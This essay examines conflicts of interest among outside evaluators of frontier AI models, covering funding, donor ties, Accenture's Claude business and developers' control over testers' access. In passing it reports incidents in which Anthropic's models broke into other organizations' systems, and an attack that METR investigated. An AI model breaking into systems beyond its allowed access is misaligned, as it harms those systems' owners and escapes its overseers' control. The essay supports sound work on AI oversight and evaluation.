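Testers have a good reply, which is that they sell credibility. If one soft report clears a model that then does something the test should have caught, the tester's name will no longer reassure anyone, and it could lose every future client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* records the same defense of rating agencies, that their business depends too heavily on investors' confidence for any single fee to be worth endangering it. But it then cites studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, that found the business model affected ratings anyway.

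Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to the reply. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditors hired by the plants themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the engineers found. The worst were far off, but a few were accurate and still in business. More accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, with a difference of about 12% in pay per audit between the lower and upper quarters of the accuracy range, although with only 17 auditors this could be chance. Plants that hired accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired a trusted auditor to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

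An AI developer that takes safety seriously could do the same and hire a strict tester, because a favorable report from a strict tester is worth more. But this only works if readers can tell strict testers from lenient ones. The head of Gujarat's regulator said the regulator knew which auditors were good, but readers of a system card often have only the developer's summary of the outside work and may never have heard of the firm that did it. Developers know much more about how a tester behaves, and a reputation among them for being easy to work with may win it more contracts than a public reputation for strictness.

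Credit rating agencies are a warning, since their whole business rested on investors' trust. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that many observers still doubt whether the fear of penalties or a damaged reputation deters agencies from favoring clients. Banker & Tradesman reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the financial crisis, did little to change who pays the agencies. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, which would help in AI, but they add that recent American history suggests that even there it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

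Having many clients can also protect a tester's independence. A firm can afford to lose a developer that provides 3% of its revenue, but it would have to lay people off if it lost one that provides 60%. Faculty, as part of Accenture, should therefore be freer than a small specialist to report unwelcome findings. But its testing team may still depend on one developer for its budget, and Accenture may sell that developer other services.

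A wide client base protects a tester from threats by one client, but less from a preference that all of its clients share. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client need not have been a disaster. Auditors still underreported pollution because nearly all of their clients wanted favorable reports. A wide client base helps more if some clients want to hear about problems. A government deciding how to regulate a model, or a company deciding whether to buy it, has reason to prefer a harsh tester. Faculty and Irregular both have government clients, which may do more to keep them candid than another AI developer as a client would.

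### Finding flaws and giving a verdict

The wish to be hired again encourages a red-teaming contractor to be candid with its client. The repeat-business argument assumes that the client dislikes bad news, but a developer hires a red team to learn about weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The developer can also easily check what the red team reports, because a prompt either gets past the safeguard or doesn't. A contractor that finds nothing looks lazy or unskilled, and is more likely to lose the next contract than one that finds many ways past the safeguard.

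This reply is strong for private bug-finding but much weaker for a public verdict on safety, because there the client is buying something else. OpenAI expects third-party assessments, unlike red teaming, to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A developer that has already made a claim benefits when a tester confirms it, at least until something goes wrong, and much of the harm may then fall on other people.

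A reassuring finding is hard to check. When a tester reports that it couldn't get a model to help with a biological weapon, the model may be incapable of helping, or the tester may have given up too early. The developer can print the same sentence in its system card either way, so it has little reason to complain about a tester who gave up. A client that hires testers to find software bugs notices poor work because it gets fewer bug reports.

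Paying testers for each flaw they find would reverse the pressure to soften findings, but it would also reward them for padding their lists. For this reason, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that verifiers receive no extra money for finding more failures, just as they should receive none for a favorable result. Padding does little harm in a private bug hunt, since the developer's engineers can discard the trivial entries. Readers of a public report usually can't, and might take a long list of minor failures as proof that a model is dangerous.

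A contractor can end up both finding flaws and judging fixes within one engagement. Months before a release, the developer has time to fix things and wants to hear about every flaw. In the last week, it wants to know whether the fixes work, and one more flaw could delay the launch. The contractor is then judging the fixes, even if its contract still calls the work red teaming. The long list of bugs it delivered earlier is weak evidence of how frankly it will report whether the fixes work.

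## Donated money and the conflicts it brings

A nonprofit that charges developers nothing can't lose fees by publishing a harsh report. But it still relies on donors to pay its staff, and those donors have their own interests and opinions. METR is a good case to study because its funding rules are stricter than those of SecureBio or Apollo Research, yet critics have still attacked its independence.

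### METR's rules on money

METR refuses money from AI companies, including payment for assessing risk, whether it tests a model itself or reviews a developer's own risk report, according to its *Featured Research*. METR names more than a dozen donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR says it has many other supporters and doesn't give amounts, so its list doesn't show how much it depends on any one donor.

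In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (*Updates*). It needs a lot of money partly because it competes with developers for staff. In a 2025 appeal for donations (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, where pay was "skyrocketing", and that fundraising limited how many it could recruit.

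METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies also covers donations made at their direction. This matters because wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's advice. A ban on personal gifts alone would still allow these donations.

This rule is fairly new. In her 2025 appeal, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. By 25 August 2026, METR's page on the donation site Every.org included the full ban. Critics didn't attack METR's funding until mid-September, so the change wasn't a response to them.

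The old limit was loose enough that a tester raising $71 million could have taken up to $35 million from employees of the companies it assessed, many of whom own shares in their employer. Barnes didn't say how much METR had received from such employees.

The new rule, at least as METR words it, still has gaps: it covers employees but doesn't mention investors or former employees who kept their shares. Pooled funds are harder to deal with. METR takes money from funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine gifts from many people and decide where to send them. If an Anthropic engineer gives to such a fund and its managers choose METR, the engineer hasn't directed the donation, and METR may never learn who gave it.

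Donation rules also don't cover a reviewer who owns shares in a developer or is married to someone who works there. METR promises more generally to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the report concerned. A reviewer with shares could reduce the conflict by selling them or staying off that review. If the reviewer did neither, METR would have to disclose the conflict in its report under that promise.

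METR has a small contract with the European AI Office to help develop methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The office enforces the EU's rules on developers, so it has no obvious reason to want lenient results. But METR has some interest in regulators continuing to take loss of control seriously, because they are paying for its expertise in that risk.

### Free use of models

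Developers do give METR free use of their models, which is valuable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several labs gave it free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them.

When a developer asks METR for an evaluation, free tokens are hardly a favor, because METR needs them to do the work. But free tokens for METR's own engineering are a benefit in kind (a gift of goods or services instead of money). METR doesn't publish an estimate of their value, so readers can't compare them with its donations. The tokens probably cost the developer much less than the listed price, so it can save METR a large bill at little expense to itself.

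Several developers supply METR with tokens, which limits the harm any one of them could do by withdrawing its share. Donors could pay for the tokens instead. In July 2026, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave $600,000 for computing to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs its own tests of models, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A similar grant would let METR pay for its research tokens like any other customer, although it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

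When METR reviews Anthropic's risk report for free, its donors pay for work that benefits a company valued at $965 billion. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work. Epoch AI tries to avoid subsidizing its partners by charging them at least as much as industry consultants would. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that outside evaluation needs "a viable business model". Donations can support a few testers generously, but they may not keep pace with the number of models that need testing.

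### The attack on METR's independence

METR became much better known in September 2026, when Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators across the industry. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Other critics argued that METR's money came from Anthropic's shareholders, that the two organizations' staff were too close, and that both belonged to the same intellectual movement.

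Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that METR has a financial conflict of interest in a post on 14 September that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarizes his claim without vouching for it. Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, owns part of Anthropic, that this stake helps fund the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they in turn support METR. If so, METR's income would depend partly on the value of a company it assesses.

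Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares hadn't literally gone to his organization. His correction is fair, but the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient Giving's founding partner, and the two are still close.

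The weakest part of Bass's claim is that the money reaches METR. METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list isn't complete. Coefficient Giving recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, the year before METR split off from the center, but that was well before the Anthropic shares moved into a nonprofit. Protos also gives METR's commitments as $142 million a year, which it gets by doubling the $71 million from six months. Donors often spread a commitment over several years, so the figure is a poor measure of METR's annual income.

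Other names on METR's list are tied more directly to Anthropic's investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. Sacks was right that METR has ties to Anthropic investors. This doesn't show that either man still owns shares or has ever tried to influence a METR report, but METR's rule against company money doesn't cover such ties.

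The claims about people are also mostly accurate, though some of the links are remote. El Destape reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which relies on the New York Post, points out that METR came out of the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate of Amodei who had worked with him at OpenAI. METR confirms this origin, but it has been separate from the center since 2023. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic, so loyalty to former employers would not obviously make her lenient toward Anthropic.

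The Blaze also mentions that Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving. That would be a serious conflict if Coefficient Giving were a large donor to METR, but nobody has shown that it is. The marriage matters more for Epoch AI, which gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving.

The movement of staff between developers and testers creates conflicts of interest even when no particular friendship does. An evaluator at a nonprofit or a contractor who hopes to work at Anthropic one day, probably for much more money, has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. These conflicts are hard to avoid because most people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at the companies that train them. A tester that refused to hire anyone from those companies would have fewer conflicts,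 but it would also miss more flaws.

### A shared view of the danger

Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. The Blaze calls it a "cultish movement" that puts the global good ahead of individuals and communities, and concludes that METR doesn't have the interests of Blaze readers in mind. This is an opinion about the movement's values. Barnes's connections to the movement as a student and the number of METR staff who came from Oxford don't show that METR got a finding wrong.

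A stronger version of the objection concerns shared beliefs. If a tester's donors, its staff and the developer it examines all believe that losing control of AI is the gravest danger, they will probably agree on which tests matter, and they may not ask whether the same effort should go into privacy, fraud or the effect on jobs. METR does concentrate on loss of control, and it plans to spend the $71 million on areas such as autonomous capabilities, the monitoring of AI agents and AI systems that improve themselves. This is a reasonable specialty, but a favorable METR report on a model covers only part of what could go wrong.

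METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) provides some evidence on whether this shared view makes METR lenient. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Respondents judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, and METR objected that the true chance could then be anywhere from zero to almost half. Anthropic also reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but METR found that one participant had never directly answered the question.

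METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR said it would likely have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Protos' description of METR's reviews as "curiously positive" doesn't fit this one well, because an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed the conclusion without criticizing the survey behind it.

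The review fits the objection about shared outlook better. METR criticized Anthropic for defining the danger too narrowly, by overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. METR and Anthropic can disagree sharply about the evidence on automated research while agreeing that it is an important question. A reviewer from outside these circles might have asked whether it deserved so much attention compared with other risks.

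METR says publicly that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. According to Protos, METR's conflict policy states that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not the complaints about investors, former colleagues or a common outlook. METR could address some of these complaints by publishing how much each large donor gives and which of those donors own shares in a developer.

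### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Secret funding can cause more trouble than any of these ties, and nonprofits can accept it too. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about its role.

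Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. The contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was setting aside some problems to keep from OpenAI so that Epoch could check scores independently.

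None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But for several weeks, people who read about FrontierMath couldn't take into account that OpenAI, whose models would be ranked on it, had paid for it and seen the answers. Some of the mathematicians might have declined to contribute if they had known. Epoch had no shareholders demanding a profit, yet it accepted a confidentiality term much like those commercial contractors sign.

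Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It lists OpenAI as a partner in creating FrontierMath and in two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, and it lists evaluation work with Google DeepMind and xAI. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. These investments give it a small financial interest in the industry it reports on.

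Epoch's donors are also far less varied than its clients. It lists donations of at least $70,000, and those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million is almost half of the total. These figures leave out smaller gifts, contract income and a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's whole income is lower. Even so, Epoch would probably have to cut most of its work if Coefficient Giving stopped donating.

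*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that outside testers in general rely on a small set of funders. If one large foundation changes its priorities, several testers may have to shrink at once, and they can't easily protect each other because they would all be applying to the same few remaining donors.

### What donors influence, and what clients influence

A client usually buys a particular piece of work, such as a test of one model before its release, and has a direct interest in the result. A donor more often supports an organization or a research program before anyone knows what it will find. Tallinn doesn't need METR to pass a particular model the way a developer does in the week before a launch. So donors mostly influence which questions a tester asks and whom it hires, and have less influence on the verdict of a single report.

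Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million specifically for a public tracker of data centers, and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Epoch could report whatever it found about data centers, but the first grant made it likely that Epoch would study them instead of something else. Similarly, a donor who pays for ten new researchers on loss of control brings in people who care about that subject and will help choose the next project.

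Such influence is harder to detect than a softened report. In Gujarat, engineers could return to a factory and show that an auditor had understated its pollution, but a study that was never done has no results to check. A reader of METR's reports can check its reasoning about AI agents, but can't see which other studies it might have done with different donors. But a missing study does less immediate harm than a false reassurance, and another tester with different funders can still carry it out.

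Donors differ less from clients when they own part of a developer. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 1% fall in its value would cost a foundation with a 0.8% stake about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. A single METR report may never move the price that much, but the foundation still has a financial reason to prefer some verdicts to others, as a client does, even if nobody profits personally and a loss would only leave the foundation with less to give away. A foundation worried about AI may also want harsh reports despite the loss, so its stake alone doesn't determine which verdicts it would prefer.

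Donated money does less to protect a nonprofit's independence when one donor provides nearly all of it. Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI as a client more easily than losing Coefficient Giving as a donor. If a finding seriously embarrassed Coefficient Giving, Epoch's staff would have much the same reason to hesitate before publishing it as a contractor with one large customer. A grant for a single study can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because the donor may decide on the next grant after reading the results.

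Finally, donors who don't care about any particular company may still prefer certain findings. People who give to METR because they fear losing control of AI may give less if METR keeps finding that the danger is remote. This would push its findings toward alarm rather than the leniency its critics suspect, and could affect a report's verdict as well as its topic. METR's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research is some evidence that it resists this pressure. The evidence would be stronger if that model had been the most capable one available, since METR can reassure people about one model and still warn them about the next.

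## Other business between tester and developer

A tester may have much more money at stake in its other business with a developer than in the grant or fee for a test. Suppose a firm charges a developer $300,000 to test a model and sells the same developer $6 million of other services a year. If a harsh report cost the firm 5% of those other sales, it would lose as much as it had earned from the test. A flat testing fee wouldn't prevent this loss, and readers of the system card usually won't know about the other sales.

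### Training data, security products and shares

A data-labeling firm such as Scale AI has a reason to please developers that buy its training data, and its testing methods can also favor them. If the same workers write the training examples and grade the tests, a model trained on the firm's data has already learned what its graders like.

Scale ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, using questions it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Around the end of 2024, researchers criticized private evaluations by firms that also sell data, and ran a simulation to see whether bias could arise without anyone cheating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the annotators at two data firms. The researchers trained one model on each stand-in's answers to 10,000 instructions, then had both stand-ins compare the two trained models on 805 prompts. The winner depended on the judge,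 as GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same model only 39% of the time.

AI stand-ins may have more uniform tastes than a firm's human workers, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide to real data firms. The bias matters most when grading depends on taste. Red teaming should be less affected, because it is easier to check whether a prompt gets past a safeguard. But a firm would be testing its own work if it supplied the examples for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and the developer then hired it to attack that model.

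In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale soon afterward. A tester partly owned by a developer has reason to be lenient with that developer's models and harsh with its rivals'. Rivals may also find it harder to trust the tester with confidential information, because it may learn things about their unreleased models that its part-owner would like to know.

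The prospect of being bought by a developer could also influence a tester. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire will use its platform to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks like contract work. Goodfire's refusal suggests its owners weren't eager to sell. But owners of another startup who hoped for such an offer would have far more to gain from the developer's goodwill than from testing fees.

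Security firms can also end up checking their own work. Irregular helps train models that it may later test, and it supplies the environments in which some tests run. A headline on ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* identifies Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm in that position would be a poor judge of how much blame belongs to the environment rather than the model.

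### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest known deal of this kind is between Anthropic and Accenture, the consultancy that bought Faculty earlier in 2026. Anthropic announced it on 18 September 2026, six days after its chief executive called for embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends). Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic, where they can watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff.

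Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. That would average at least $200 million a year from each, while METR's recent fundraising brought in commitments of about $71 million in total. The companies describe this investment only as an expectation, and they haven't disclosed how much of Anthropic's share would go to Accenture. Accenture can evaluate other developers, and Anthropic can hire other evaluators.

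The two companies already did a great deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice within Accenture built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A statement in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* describes this as Anthropic's "largest ever deployment".

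Accenture is therefore both a customer of Anthropic and a seller of services that depend on Claude. Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer, which should make Accenture less afraid of upsetting it than a small testing firm would be. But Accenture also does better when other companies trust Claude. If Faculty found and published a serious flaw, Accenture's consultants might have to explain it to clients they had advised to install the model. Accenture therefore has a reason to prefer favorable test results even if Anthropic never puts any pressure on it.

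Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture is therefore less dependent on Claude, since it can steer clients toward OpenAI's models. But if it goes on to evaluate OpenAI too, it would have sales at stake with both developers whenever it compared their models, and alarming findings about frontier models in general could hurt its business with both.

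While arranging to pay Accenture, Anthropic was also negotiating with METR about embedded evaluation that METR would fund itself. Reuters reported that METR's evaluators already had employee-level access in mid-October, when Anthropic's other evaluator partnerships were still at an early stage, with more limited access. Anthropic hadn't committed to one type of tester, and METR got deeper access sooner than Accenture did.

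### The researchers' criteria

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

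Accenture, Irregular, Apollo Research and METR all seem to meet the ownership condition, since none is known to belong to a frontier developer. The condition would probably rule out Scale AI if the signatories count a 49% stake as ownership. It doesn't cover investors who back both a tester and a developer. For example, Thrive Capital, which was reportedly helping to lead Irregular's latest funding round, is also a major investor in OpenAI.

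The condition on other business separates the four much more clearly:

- **Accenture** fails it on any ordinary reading, because it runs a whole practice around Claude.
- **Irregular** probably fails as well, because of its work on training and defending models, though it doesn't publish enough about its revenue to show how large this work is.
- **Apollo** would fail if a frontier developer bought much of its monitoring software, Watcher, but it is unclear whether any of the developers it evaluates has become a significant customer.
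- **METR** passes, since it sells nothing to developers. The free tokens it gets for its own research are an awkward case. They aren't commercial business in the usual sense, but losing them would cost METR money.

There is no public evidence that any of the four accepts payment that depends on its findings. But the signatories also ruled out any "other reward", which is much broader. If a developer gave repeat work or better access only to testers who wrote favorable reports, that would reward their findings even if no contract mentioned it. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, because a developer can always give another reason for its choice, so a tester's promise to meet this condition is hard to check.

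Anthropic defines independence differently. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes evaluators that own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is more likely to meet this definition than the researchers' definition. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if it received all of the $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the total. A firm of this size can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

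Faculty could depend financially on Anthropic even if Accenture's shareholders would barely notice the loss of Anthropic's business. If a quarter of Anthropic's expected investment went to Faculty, that would be $50 million a year, or about $125,000 for each of the 400 or so staff who moved to Accenture. Losing it could lead to layoffs at Faculty. Both definitions are useful because a tester may soften its findings out of fear of losing a client or because it has a stake in the product's success. Anthropic's definition mainly addresses the first reason, while the researchers' condition on other business also covers the second.

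### What financial auditors may not sell

The United States faced a similar problem with company auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* draws the lesson for AI that "financial dependence undermines oversight".

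The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit, acting as its management and giving it legal advice. The auditor can still sell most other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the company's board approves them in advance. Listed companies also have to disclose what they pay their auditor for the audit and for other work, so investors can compare the two.

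Much of this list is there to stop auditors from checking their own work. An accountant who designed a client's financial systems couldn't report a fault in them without admitting a mistake. By the same reasoning, Irregular shouldn't test defenses it helped to build, and Apollo shouldn't judge how well a developer monitors its agents if the developer uses Watcher. The same problem would arise for SecureBio, a nonprofit, because it supplies training data to developers.

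These bans fit Accenture less well, since they cover what an auditor sells to its client, and much of Accenture's business is using Claude and helping others use it. Separate rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fit better. They prohibit direct business relationships between an auditor and its client, except where the auditor is an ordinary customer or provides professional services. In 2004, an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had gone into business with the software company PeopleSoft while auditing it. Ernst & Young's consultants had been installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies. Under such rules, Accenture could probably let its own developers use Claude Code, but it would struggle to defend a joint business group.

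Nobody has applied rules like these to AI testers. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Once it is listed, the law will limit what its financial auditor can sell it, but not what a firm that tests its models can sell it.

Applying the whole list to AI could discourage some firms from testing. Every publicly traded company must buy an audit, so an accounting firm can give up consulting for a client and still earn a living from auditing. AI testers have no such guaranteed demand. If a small security firm had to choose between testing models and building defenses, it might well choose defenses. Studies also disagree about how much consulting fees harmed the quality of financial audits. Mandatory disclosure would be a less burdensome first step. If each system card listed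 all payments between the developer and its testers, readers could see which testers had large sales at stake, and no tester would have to give up any business.

### Anthropic's and Accenture's case

Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding should eventually replace direct payment of evaluators, but no such system exists yet and the company considers the work urgent. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about fees, because if METR examines a company using donated money and Faculty examines the same company using Anthropic's, readers can compare their reports.

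Pooled funding wouldn't resolve the conflict over Accenture's other business, however. Even if a government paid Faculty, Accenture would still earn money from installing Claude, so the researchers' objection would remain after Anthropic had carried out its long-term plan.

Anthropic also argues that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI, and that this will improve its evaluations. The argument has some merit. Some failures appear only when a model has access to a company's files and software, and a consultancy that installs models for many clients is more likely to have seen them than a research group. But this expertise comes from the same commercial relationship that creates the conflict. Financial auditors defended consulting in much the same way, claiming that it helped them understand their clients.

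Accenture recommends models to its clients, who may blame it if a model that Faculty had cleared deletes or leaks their data. It therefore has good reason to find such flaws and tell Anthropic about them. It has less reason to publish them before Anthropic has fixed them, and little commercial reason to dwell on dangers that its clients wouldn't notice, such as a model helping a stranger design a pathogen.

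Accenture's size is the other advantage, because it could hire and train evaluators much faster than a nonprofit that has to raise the money first. Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier developer, and METR and Apollo are too small to supply them alone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organizations. Anthropic stresses that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whoever evaluates them.

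### The nonprofit's dependence on access

METR meets the researchers' conditions best, but it still can't examine an unreleased model, internal records or a training run unless the developer gives it access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the tester next time, without having to cancel a contract.

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic was punishing METR. Neither company was obliged to keep providing access, so either could let it lapse without giving a reason.

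Even a government tester with UK AISI's size and public funding can face the same problem. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing.

A developer can also restrict access without refusing it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited versions of models, little information and not enough time. OpenAI's November agreements show that scope, time and depth of access are all open to bargaining. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A second METR assessment depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce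 gets six weeks at first, and both sides intend to add about eight weeks with deeper access in 2027.

Giving access in stages is sensible, because a developer will want to see whether a tester can keep secrets before showing it more. But it also means the tester always has future access to lose. In October, SecureBio was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic didn't say that this would depend on what SecureBio found, but SecureBio's staff were surely aware that the company they were reviewing would make the decision.

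Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information during work with outsiders. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, later wrote that he had seen outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He may have a grievance against OpenAI. Even if the firings were justified, thezvi expects them to make other employees more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

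METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that a tester can depend on a developer for access and still disagree with it. On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement three weeks after Anthropic had announced METR's employee-level access, and shortly before the planned share sale.

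METR was in an unusually strong position to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic had just presented METR's access as proof of its openness, so cutting METR off for disagreeing would have embarrassed the company. A little-known nonprofit would have less protection. Outsiders also can't tell whether METR would have pushed harder on some points if it hadn't needed access again.

### Which dependence is worse

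Faculty, like METR, needs Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Claude model, so Accenture's commercial ties add to a problem the nonprofit also has. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers who invite evaluators in can still restrict what they report, and that developers who also pay them can create conflicts of interest.

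Losing a developer's goodwill would probably also hurt METR less than it would hurt a firm that earns most of its money from developers. METR would keep its donors and staff and could still test models after release. A firm like Irregular could lose testing, defense work and help with training all at once, along with part of the value its investors paid for.

Access is harder to replace, though. A contractor that loses Anthropic as a client can look for others, but only Anthropic can show a tester Anthropic's internal records. METR works with several developers, which can reduce the risk, but good relations with OpenAI won't help it find out what happened in a training run at Anthropic.

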